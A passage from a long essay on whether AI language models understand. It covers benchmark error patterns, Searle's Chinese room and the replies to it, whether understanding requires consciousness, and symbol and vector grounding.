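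About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). More reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. When the researchers cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions and worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

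These errors are evidence against the claim that current models fully understand what is in a picture, but they have little bearing on whether the models understand English or arithmetic. On families without images, which do bear on language, the nine best models did better, scoring between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. In 8% of all wrong answers, a model had either solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. The altered moral scenarios revealed the same kind of shortcut.

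People make mistakes on this exam too. Four people attempted each of the original questions without tools, and 90.8% of their answers were right, which is lower than the single-try scores of the five best models. That figure overstates human accuracy, because the researchers had already discarded any question that fewer than three of the four got right. They didn't give people the variants or ask anyone the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 86%.

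### Inconsistent models and inconsistent people

We don't conclude from a single slip that a person doesn't understand arithmetic, and people are also inconsistent in more systematic ways. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) discusses one example, in which people correctly apply Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given evidence, to a statistical problem but disapprove of someone else who applies it when judging other people. As the title indicates, language models do the same. It would be strange to say that this shows a lack of understanding in the models but only the influence of a social norm in people.

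A highly capable system can also be inconsistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found that a chess program that plays better than any human gave different evaluations to equivalent positions. A beginner who misjudged every position but gave equivalent positions the same evaluation would be more consistent than the program, yet would understand much less about chess.

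Read strictly, the definition that Mancoridis and colleagues give would deny understanding to nearly everyone, because it requires a system's interpretation to match the correct one in every case. A poet who once miscounted the syllables of a haiku would fail. The definition needs to allow for slips, so the distinction between competence and performance matters again. A slip is an occasional error in something a person can normally do, whereas a misconception or a missing ability produces the same error repeatedly. Testers can tell the two apart more easily in a model than in a person, because they can ask the model the same question many times without it remembering earlier attempts. By this test, GPT-6.2 Astra's visual errors look like gaps in its abilities, and the occasional wrong answers of less consistent models look more like slips.

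Keller and Eisenmann object to treating such gaps as proof that a model understands nothing. Abilities come in degrees and in parts, so a model can fall significantly short of human performance without lacking the ability entirely. GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme and notice a failed rhyme, but it couldn't reliably write rhymes. It seems more accurate to say that it had some of the abilities that make up an understanding of rhyme than to say that it had all or none of them.

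Inconsistency does make a good score on one task a less reliable guide to how a system will do on others. Examiners can rely on long experience of how students go wrong, but models make different mistakes, as their trouble with counting mugs shows. A hospital that wants a model to read scans would therefore learn more from testing it repeatedly on scans than from its results in medical exams.

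## The Chinese room and whether understanding needs consciousness

Nobody could build Block's look-up table, but the philosopher John Searle raised a similar objection to programs that already existed. His paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) discussed software from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it badly burned and leaves the restaurant in a rage without paying. Most readers will say that he didn't eat it, even though they aren't told this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI held that such a program literally understands the story and also explains how people understand stories.

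Searle tested this by imagining himself in the computer's place. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching it to the first, then a third with rules for which characters to hand back. He recognises the characters only by their shapes. Without his knowing, the people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions". They call the English rules "a program" and the characters he returns "answers". In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the people outside so good at writing them, that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. Searle concluded that the computer doesn't understand the stories, because he has the same input, program and output as the computer and understands nothing of them.

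The people outside the room also give Searle stories and questions in English, a detail that retellings often leave out. He answers equally well in both languages, so an observer who saw only the answers would rate him the same in each. Yet he knows that the English stories are about hamburgers, while in Chinese he knows only which symbols follow which. If that is right, the difference between understanding and not understanding can't lie in the answers.

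### From the room to a general argument

The room supports the third step of a more general argument:

1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shape, whatever the symbols stand for.
2. Minds have contents. A belief that it is raining is about rain, and it is true only if it is raining.
3. Form does not suffice for content. Someone could carry out any formal procedure without knowing what the symbols were about.
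4. Therefore running a program does not suffice for having a mind, or for understanding anything.

Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality", though the term has nothing special to do with intending. Searle also pointed out that a belief has no particular symbolic form. An English speaker and a French speaker can both believe that it is raining and express that belief in different symbols.

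Searle believed that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines. He allowed that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too, and that Martians might think with a different chemistry. He denied only that anything could understand *solely* because it ran the right program. He had no objection to using computers to model the mind, but he held that simulating a mind doesn't produce understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet.

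Step 4 is weaker than the conclusion people usually draw from it. A computer that runs a program might still understand because of something else, such as its hardware or its connections to the world. Searle went further and said that a programmed computer's understanding is zero. This requires the extra claim that ordinary computers lack whatever in brains produces understanding. He called this the brain's "causal powers" and compared it to the chemistry of milk production and photosynthesis. But he never said what the powers were, so nobody can check a computer for them.

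### Replies to Searle

Searle's paper answers objections he met when he presented the argument at several universities before publication. The most common, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stacks of characters and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the reply attributes understanding to a distributed system. Searle answered by supposing that the man memorises everything. The man can then do all the work in his head and leave the room, because no part of the system is outside him. He still doesn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger", and Searle inferred that the system doesn't know either, since it is only a part of the man.

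This inference assumes that a part of a person can't do anything that the person can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports a counterexample from the philosopher Jack Copeland, in which part of a cricketer's brain may solve the equations for catching a ball even if the cricketer doesn't know the mathematics. The philosopher David Cole suggests asking the room personal questions. If someone asks in Chinese about its height or its breakfast, the answers won't describe Searle's. The same program could also answer in Korean as a different character, with different memories and no knowledge of Chinese. Cole argues that any understanding would belong to a character that the running program creates, so we can learn little about it from Searle's ignorance of Chinese.

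Searle complained that the systems reply assumes that the system understands. He has a point, because the main reason to think it does is that it gives fluent answers, and the dispute is about whether fluent answers are enough. But his own argument wrongly infers that the system doesn't understand Chinese from the fact that the man doesn't. The systems reply therefore removes his reason for denying that the system understands, but gives little reason to believe that it does.

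Supporters of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room knows nothing about hamburgers. They propose to put it in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it can see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle imagined himself inside the robot's head. Some of the symbols that reach him come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this and still doesn't understand the symbols. He added that the reply concedes his main point, because it makes understanding depend on relations with the world as well as on a program. Many of his critics accept this. Jerry Fodor, for example, agreed that a program isn't enough, but objected that putting an uncomprehending man in the robot's head is one peculiar way of connecting symbols to the world, and that its failure doesn't show that every way would fail. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connection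 was.

The brain simulator reply concerns a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. If this machine doesn't understand Chinese, it is hard to see why the speaker does. Searle responded by replacing the neurons with water pipes, connected in the same way as the neurons in the brain. A man looks up which valves to turn, and the right Chinese answer comes out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. On his view, the system copies the pattern of firing but not what the firing produces in a brain. In the original room, Searle could report from the inside that he understood no Chinese. Since nobody can report from inside the pipes, this version of the argument depends on our sense that plumbing isn't the kind of thing that understands. But someone walking around inside an enlarged brain would see chemicals passing between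 cells, which wouldn't look like understanding either.

Masley's *AI and Folk Cartesianism* gives a version of a well-known argument that makes the brain simulator harder to dismiss. Suppose a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip that sends and receives the same signals at the same times. The rest of your brain gets the same signals as before, so you behave as before and still say you see a tree when you look at one. Masley thinks it would be very strange if your experience had dimmed or disappeared while you went on describing it normally. The surgeon then replaces more neurons, one at a time, until most of your brain is silicon. If you understood Chinese at the start, there is no obvious point at which you would stop understanding it.

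This argument does not show conclusively that experience would survive, because the chips guarantee the same reports either way. It also does not refute Searle's main claim, because the chips physically affect one another as the neurons did, and Searle allowed that other materials might produce understanding. The argument is mainly a problem for people who think that nothing made of silicon can understand.

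The other minds reply says that we judge whether other people understand Chinese by what they say and do, so it is only fair to judge a computer the same way. Searle answered that he was asking *what* we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know they have it. He is right that these are different questions, and Dr Decode, who treats a test score only as evidence, would agree. But anyone who has to make a decision about a particular machine needs some evidence. For dogs and apes, Searle relied on their sensible behaviour and on their being made of the same stuff as us. If aliens spoke superb Chinese but had nothing like neurons, his account would give us no way to find out whether they understood it.

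### Six thousand years per word

Daniel Dennett and others thought that the Chinese room story persuades people by hiding how much the man would have to do. Readers picture someone with a phrase book and a pile of cards. A program that could handle any conversation would need a vast store of information about the world, the other speaker and the conversation so far, and would have to use it fast enough to reply.

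The man in the Chinese room would be far too slow to run a modern language model by hand. A model that uses all of its 100 billion parameters does about 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token, which is often just part of a word. At one operation per second, without sleeping, he would need about 6,300 years to produce one token and about 76,000 years to produce a reply of a dozen tokens.

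Paul and Patricia Churchland compared the Chinese room argument to the reasoning of someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. The moving magnet does produce such waves, but a hand might wave it three times a second, whereas visible light oscillates at least 400 trillion times a second. The room stays dark because the magnet moves too slowly, so the darkness isn't evidence that light is something other than electromagnetic waves.

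Searle's paper supports an answer. He wrote that a program's formal properties have no power except to produce the next step when the machine runs. If so, a faster machine only gets through more steps, whereas electromagnetic waves become visible when they oscillate fast enough. He also has good reason to doubt that speed alone matters to understanding. If a drug slowed a Chinese speaker's brain a millionfold, she couldn't hold a normal conversation, but it isn't clear that she would no longer understand Chinese.

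The point about complexity is a stronger objection to Searle's argument. Searle called it "quite obvious" that he would understand no Chinese, and he was right about himself. But nobody has reliable intuitions about whether a system with 100 billion adjustable parts understands Chinese. The critics have shown that imagining a man with some cards is a poor way to find out, but not that the system would understand.

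### A trained network instead of a rule book

Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, describes people who believe that language models have passed the Turing test but deny that the models are intelligent, as the Chinese room argument would suggest. Searle had hand-written scripts in mind, but he meant the argument to cover any formal procedure, and it does apply to a trained network. The man in the room could look up the network's parameters, multiply and add without learning any Chinese, however long he did this.

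Language models differ from Schank's program in where the contents of the rule book come from. Schank's programmers knew about restaurants and wrote down what they knew, so Searle could plausibly say that any meaning in the program was really in the minds of the people who wrote it and the people who read its output. Nobody writes down what each parameter in a language model stands for, and researchers have to investigate after training what, if anything, the parameters represent. The people who wrote the training text did mean something by it, and so do the users, but the engineers are no longer a likely source of whatever grasp the model has of hamburgers.

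Long before ChatGPT, some philosophers thought that neural networks would make a difference to whether a machine could understand. The Churchlands accepted Searle's verdict on the room but thought that brains work by transforming vectors, and that Searle had described the wrong kind of computation. Andy Clark agreed with Searle that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants. In 1991 he argued that the brain's flexible, fine-grained structure was what mattered, and that a neural network could share it. On a model-based account, that structure could decide whether a network understands. Searle's objection would remain, because he regards a network as one more formal procedure.

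Robert Wright argues in NonZero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* that language models have refuted the classic form of the Chinese room argument. Searle said that computers have syntax, or rules for handling symbols, but no semantics, or meaning. Wright replies that language models do have a kind of semantics, and illustrates it with a graph that plots dangerous animals by lethality and speed. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2), so the rattlesnake is 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. A language model's vectors place words on a similar map with thousands of dimensions, where "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree", and the model uses this map to produce replies. Wright points out that neither the man in the room nor his rule book contains such a map.

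Wright expects the objection that such a map relates words only to one another, and answers that many models now also accept images. If you point a phone's camera at an apple, the model can name it, tell you it is a fruit and suggest a dessert. He defines understanding as information processing that works in broadly the same way as the processing behind human understanding. He treats whether the system feels anything as a separate question.

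The best defense of Searle starts with the labels "lethality" and "speed" that Wright wrote on the axes of his graph. Without them, his map is three pairs of numbers, which could equally well be the prices and weights of three items in a shop. A man who did a language model's arithmetic by hand might discover that one vector was closer to a second than to a third without knowing that any of them concerned a snake. With thousands of dimensions, a rival interpretation that fitted would be much harder to find. Even then, an observer is the one who notices that the map matches the world, and Searle could deny that this match makes the map *about* the world. Adding a camera would only give the man more numbers, as it did in the robot.

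This answer protects step 3, but Searle then has to say what brains have besides signals, since the signals in a brain don't come with labels either. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that Searle's reasoning, applied consistently, would show that brains can't understand anything. Wright hasn't proved that form is sufficient for content, but he has shown that "only a syntax" is a poor description of what goes on in a language model. If the missing ingredient is the right kind of connection to snakes and apples, a camera might help to supply it, but neither the map nor the camera would help if the missing ingredient is consciousness.

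### Does understanding have to feel like something?

By 2010 Searle was describing the Chinese room as an argument about consciousness as well as intentionality. Wright objects that the 1980 paper never mentions consciousness. The paper does mention it once, in passing, but Wright is correct that the argument doesn't rest on it. Others have linked the room to consciousness more directly. The philosopher Terry Horgan thinks the room's real lesson is that a state can't be genuinely about anything unless it belongs to an experience. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks that even a robot with the right connections to the world would lack the feeling of understanding. Pope Leo XIV takes a similar view of AI systems in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, writing that they "do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean" (quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective's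 *Don't dethrone consciousness!*).

The experience requirement is most convincing when the thing to be understood is itself an experience. A counsellor who has never lost anyone may know how long grief tends to last, who is likely to need help and what not to say. A widow could accept all this and still be right to say that the counsellor doesn't understand what grief is like. Imagination can partly make up for this. A friend who wonders why the widow hasn't cleared out her husband's wardrobe can picture opening the door, seeing the coats and having to decide about each one. The friend then grasps her reason from her point of view, as well as knowing the general rule that widows often keep coats. A system without experience might know the rule, but it would have no experience to draw on to imagine her situation.

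But experience is not enough to understand someone else's grief, and it can get in the way. A man who was devastated by his wife's death may assume that the widow feels the same, when in fact she is mostly relieved. The counsellor, who has listened to her, may understand her better than he does.

The main argument against requiring consciousness is that feeling you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overestimated how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and lowered their ratings after trying to explain how the devices work. Understanding can also be present without the feeling, since a physicist who is asleep still understands relativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary case in which someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and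 you correctly say 12, although your inner experience was of hearing "10 and 14". Even if this kind of mismatch happened every time, you would still pass an arithmetic test.

These examples show that the feeling of understanding can occur without understanding, and vice versa. They don't show that a being with no experience at all could understand anything. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness can say that the sleeping physicist understands relativity because she *could* think about it consciously. Searle seems to have held a similar view, since Wright reports that he thought an unconscious state can be about something only if it could become conscious. Anyone who takes this view has to explain what the possibility of conscious thought adds when the physicist can already solve the equations, teach them and find the mistakes in other people's work.

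Philosophical zombies pose a further difficulty for the view that understanding requires consciousness. These are imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. If the view is correct, a zombie physicist understands no physics, even though her papers are as good as anyone's and her colleagues could never tell. Natural selection couldn't have favoured real understanding over the zombie's version, because the two have the same effects. The view could still be true, but it wouldn't help anyone choose a physicist.

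### Masley on understanding without experience

In September 2026, Masley argued that our thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. Where they do, he argued, they need only access consciousness, the sharing of information among many parts of a mind, and current AI models can replicate the relevant aspects of it. He doesn't assume that any AI system has experiences or claim that AI can do all the thinking people can. He can't think as Einstein did, he points out, but he still counts as a thinker. He is arguing against a picture of the mind he calls "folk Cartesianism", after René Descartes, in which an inner observer watches our experiences like a film and nothing counts as thought without that observer.

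The second part of Masley's earlier essay, *AI and Folk Cartesianism*, contains much of the supporting argument. Masley first tries to show that we know our own experience less well than we think. Most of us would struggle to pick out the shape of our visual field from a set of drawings, though we have seen it all our lives. People who learn to like coffee often can't say whether the taste has changed or only their reaction to it. He concludes that introspection, like any other source of information, is fallible.

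Masley then argues that if the real meaning of "cat" were a private experience, no two people could check that they meant the same thing. Children learn the word in situations that other people can observe, with nods and corrections from adults. People also understand "neutrino" and "democracy" without attaching any particular experience to them. Masley infers that a machine could in principle learn what words mean without having experiences.

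The argument about introspection has the same problem as the fuel gauge, because we might misjudge our experiences and still need them. "Neutrino" is better evidence, because it shows that we can understand a word without an experience specific to it. Someone who thinks understanding needs consciousness could reply that the web of words has to be tied to experience somewhere, and that physicists know about neutrinos from instruments they can see. But the instruments provide information, which a computer connected to them would also get. Masley's case relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of. Searle rejected that view, so he would say that Masley had described something that works like understanding without necessarily being understanding.

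Masley's "mostly" also allows exceptions. He grants that describing red in terms of wavelengths and memories doesn't convey what red looks like. Someone blind from birth can understand the optics of red light and why stop signs are red, but probably can't understand what red looks like.

Masley worries most about what people infer from the claim that AI can't really think. Many conclude that it will never discover anything new or reason through a case it hasn't seen before. That doesn't follow from the view that understanding requires conscious experience, because this requirement narrows what counts as understanding without changing what a system can do. GPT-6 Astra would have done just as well at the ARC-AGI-3 games whether or not understanding requires experience.

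## How words and internal states come to be about the world

Many of Searle's critics agreed that symbols need the right connection to the world before they can be about anything, and Fodor admitted that nobody knew what that connection was. Harnad (1990) treated this as a problem in its own right in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. The words in a book get their meaning from readers, and Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them if it handles them only by their shapes.

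Harnad's example is a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition consists of more Chinese words, which the learner also has to look up, and Harnad calls this a "merry-go-round". Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out what the words mean. Scholars have deciphered ancient languages, but they started with a first language and a good idea of what people write about. Someone learning Chinese from the dictionary as a *first* language would have nothing to start from, and Harnad thought a purely symbolic program was in this position.

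The circle of definitions breaks once some words get their meaning another way. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, models a dictionary as a network of words to work out how many a reader must already know to learn the rest from definitions. In Harnad's view, we learn the first words through our senses. We store something like copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina, which let us judge how alike two horses look. To tell horses from mules, we also need a detector for the features that only horses have, and the word "horse" becomes a name for whatever sets off the detector. After that, "a zebra is a horse with stripes" can teach the word "zebra" to someone who has never seen one.

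Harnad suggested neural networks as a way to learn the detectors and didn't count them as symbol systems, so his argument doesn't apply directly to language models. But a network that receives only text might still connect words only to other words, as a dictionary does.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) made this case against language models with a story in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

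The octopus handles small talk well, since a friendly reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope, but it has seen B respond warmly to similarly worded messages, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself. When an angry bear chases A, she grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon, but the octopus has no useful advice. Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

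Behind the story is a definition. Bender and Koller treat meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. To understand *e* is to work out *i*. If a photographer asks you to "do a Napoleon", you have to work out that you should put a hand inside your coat. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
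2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. No system can learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning, and so cannot understand language.

The first premise is plausible for "coconut". In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) allow an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit, for example from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet". Few words are like this, so the exception doesn't help much.

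The second premise was true of GPT-2 but not of today's chatbots. Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained *only* to predict text, whereas developers also train chatbots on human ratings, and often on images and the results of running code. So even if the argument is sound, it shows only that a chatbot couldn't have learned meaning from the first stage of its training.

The third premise is the weakest. One side of a relation can reveal a lot about the other if the other helped to produce it. Someone who had only a table of distances between towns could draw a good map of them, because the positions of the towns determine the distances. Text also depends on what it describes. People usually report events in the order in which they happened, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered", and they mention coconuts with palm trees more often than with snow. But the table doesn't show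 which way is north, or whether the map is a mirror image. A defender of Bender and Koller can therefore still make a weaker claim, that text reveals how things are arranged but not which things they are.

Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough conversation test. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models now often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. The octopus learned from only two people's chat, whereas language models train on hundreds of billions of words, presumably including advice about dealing with bears. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell the story with an octopus that the islanders might never detect. This version separates whether the octopus's word "coconut" is about coconuts from whether the octopus can pass as human.

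### Joining a chain of use

Bender and Koller note that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. People often fail such tests with words they use well. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, because others in his linguistic community could tell the difference. Saul Kripke made a similar point about names. Someone who knows only that Napoleon was a French general can still talk about Napoleon, because they learned the name from people who learned it from others, in a chain that goes back to people who knew him.

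Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Suppose that in 1750, before anyone knew the chemical makeup of water, a person on Earth and an exact double on Twin Earth both say "water". Nothing in their minds distinguishes them, yet Putnam held that the person on Earth is talking about H₂O and the double about XYZ. If he was right, what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and history.

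Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to AI. They argue that a model's word "coconut" may refer to coconuts simply because the model learned it from sentences written by people who were talking about coconuts. Ants that happened to trace the word in the sand would have no such connection to coconuts.

A chain of use can make a word refer to a person without giving the system that produces the word any understanding of that person. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss n-gram models, simple programs that choose each word based on which words followed the previous few in some body of text. They argue that when such a program prints "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, because it derives from text by people who were referring to him. Yet the program is little more than a table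 of word counts, and nobody would say it understands Shakespeare.

Whether a language model joins the chain is also debatable. Kripke thought that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" doesn't intend this, and so starts a new chain. A photocopier has no intentions, but its copies carry the author's, whereas most of a chatbot's sentences are new and have no human author whose intention they could carry. The hardest case for the theory is a name that a model invents for something new, because there is no earlier use for the chain to lead back to.

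### Relations among concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role, or how it relates to other concepts. Knowing what "bachelor" means is mostly knowing how it relates to "unmarried" and "man". On this view, a language model could capture much of what words mean without a camera, because its vectors preserve many of these relations. Twin Earth is an obvious difficulty, since "water" has the same relations on both planets but refers to different things.

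The distances between colours narrow down which word refers to which colour, but don't settle it. A screen mixes each colour from red, green and blue light, so three numbers from 0 to 100 give the colour a place in a cube. Red is at (100, 0, 0), blue at (0, 0, 100) and cyan at (0, 100, 100), which puts cyan 100 units from blue and 173 from red. If you swap the first and third numbers of every colour, cyan moves to where yellow was and red trades places with blue, but every distance stays the same. Counting the original, 48 arrangements of the cube preserve all the distances. A system that had only the distances would have 48 equally good ways to match its colour words to colours. Giving it the positions of red, green and blue would leave only one.

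Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick ran a similar test in 2022 on models trained only on text. They showed each model some colour codes with the matching colour words, then gave it other codes and asked for the words. They also taught models what "left" meant in a small grid drawn with text characters, then tested them on "right". The smaller models struggled, but the largest, GPT-3, extended what it had learned to several words that weren't among the examples. Colour codes are common on web pages, and a model might have remembered some of them, so Patel and Pavlick also used rotated codes, which make remembered numbers wrong but preserve the relations among the colours.

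The experiment suggests that a text-trained model can learn much of the structure of colour or direction before anyone connects that structure to examples, much as Harnad's reader can learn "zebra" once they know "horse" and "stripes". GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do. Repeating the experiment with leading models would be difficult because many were also trained on images.

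### Has training given the model's states a job?

Coelho Mollo and Millière call Harnad's problem, as it applies to language models, the "vector grounding problem". The problem is to explain how a model's vectors could be about dogs or uranium, and not just about other vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière also distinguish at least five things that researchers mean by "grounding".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
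|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Football" and the sight of a pitch |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of a word | Asking someone to rephrase a garbled remark |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | A medical program that looks up rules about infections |

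They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect representations to more representations. Linking "horse" to a stored picture of a horse doesn't explain what makes the picture a picture of horses. This argument is slightly unfair to Harnad, who also relied on the causal path from real horses to the retina. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

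Coelho Mollo and Millière's own solution has two conditions, which they take from mainstream theories of how brain states represent things. First, an internal state must carry information about its target, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, the system must have the state *because* it carries that information, which makes carrying it the state's function. Similarly, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise, because pumping kept our ancestors alive. Certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. Because they have this function, which smoke lacks, their firing is an error when an optical illusion makes them respond to an edge that isn't there.

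Models trained on text meet the first condition fairly easily, because information can pass from person to person. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can still talk about it. The second condition is harder to meet, because a model learning to predict text succeeds by getting the next token right, whether or not the sentence is true.

Their main argument therefore concerns later training. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more truthful one, and software then adjusts the model to make the chosen answers more likely. The judges would choose "The capital of Australia is Canberra" over "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Training preserves the internal states that lead to "Canberra" because they carry information about Australia, so carrying that information becomes their function. The model will still sometimes say false things, but these now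 count as errors about the world.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal part of training could determine whether a system means anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states mean anything is a separate question from how impressive the system is. Schüle thinks this training mostly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representations much as they were (*On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, 2024). This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because a state's function can depend on why the state persists as well as on why it first arose.

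A more serious problem is that judges reward what they *believe* to be true. If they all thought that Sydney was Australia's capital, training would favour "Sydney", so one could say that the model's states have the function of tracking the judges' opinions. This objection has less force when a computer checks the answers, for example by running a program the model has written, because a program that crashes fails the check whatever the judges believe.

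Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that in some narrow domains, learning to predict text can be enough to make a network's internal states about the world. There are many more ways to describe situations than situations themselves, so a network with limited capacity can often predict better by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is a network trained on moves from the board game Othello.

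Coelho Mollo and Millière set quite a low standard for grounding. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a blog post of theirs, objects that engineers also tune the internal states of simple controllers, like one that might hold an oven at a set temperature, to guide successful behaviour. The two philosophers can accept that such a device represents the temperature, because they don't claim that grounding amounts to understanding. The neurons that detect edges, for example, don't understand edges. At most, grounding is one requirement for understanding.

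### One therapist, two patients

Chen and colleagues describe a case in which history seems to matter to understanding itself. An AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions. It has never met Alex B., who is so similar in every relevant way that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Many people will want to say that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. Its internal model and abilities fit both women equally well, so only its history can explain the difference.

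The causal-history requirement helps explain why a record is about one person and not another. Suppose the system has recorded that the sister of a patient, Alex, is ill. The record is about Alex's sister, so its truth depends on her health, even if Alex B. has a sister too. Without the causal history, nothing would make the record about Alex's sister rather than Alex B.'s.

But suppose an AI therapist that already knows Alex meets Alex B. for the first time, and all its suggestions fit her perfectly, from the first one on. It would be strange to say that it didn't understand her at the start, when it could already help her as well as it could help Alex. A requirement that makes the quality of understanding depend on whom the system has met seems too strict.

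Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a more extreme version of this result. They imagine an untrained network whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a trained language model. It would give the same answers as the trained model, but they hold that its states would be about nothing, because it has no history that could give them a function. Even a brief period of training would begin to change that. A person who asked both models about uranium would get equally useful answers, though at first they would have better evidence for trusting the trained model, because its success isn't a coincidence.

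A more moderate position is that history determines what a system's understanding is about, while its internal model or its abilities determine how good that understanding is. The therapist's records are about Alex, but they would be an excellent basis for understanding Alex B. once someone applied them to her.

### Cameras, bodies and tools

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera would not solve the grounding problem, because it supplies information without giving the system's states the function of carrying it. They discuss CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match photographs with captions, and doubt that its states represent anything beyond what the matching task requires. But that task seems to require a lot. A good way to match "a dog in the snow" to the right photograph is to have a state that responds to dogs, and training would keep that state because it responds to dogs. If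 learning to predict Othello moves can give a state the function of tracking the board, then learning to match captions can presumably give one the function of tracking dogs.

Their point is more convincing for robots. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps and a separate controller moves the robot. Nobody trains the language model on whether the movements succeed, so adding the robot doesn't connect the model's states to the world any better. This is roughly Searle's complaint about the man in the robot's head. In other robots, a single network learns to turn images and instructions into movements. If picking up a cup depends on where the cup is, training will favour internal states that register its position. In their 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series as recent examples, and now find such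 systems the most interesting cases of multimodal and embodied AI.

Tools give an AI system contact with the world even if it has no body. A chatbot that looks up the temperature in Oslo gets a reading that a thermometer there produced a few minutes ago, too recently to be in any training text. But the lookup doesn't change the model's parameters, so on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account the tool adds new functions only if developers also train the model on the results. It may also be unclear whether the language model, its external memory or the whole arrangement represents the temperature. This is the same choice as whether to credit an embedded system or a distributed one.

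The kind of contact a system needs with the world depends on what it is meant to understand. Chen and colleagues note that an agent in a virtual world needs the right connection to virtual objects, not physical ones. A model playing an ARC-AGI-3 game already has this connection, because its actions change the game and it sees the result, and a body would not improve it.

Even a system in good contact with the world may not divide it up as people do. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may have partly "alien" contents because its training is so unusual. A state that researchers label "dog" might track something slightly different, such as animals that people photograph at home.

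### Training on machine-made text

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. Chen and colleagues point out that this can improve a system's performance while weakening its link to the world. Training each new model on the output of the one before can cause "model collapse", an irreversible decline in which later models reflect the original data less and less accurately.

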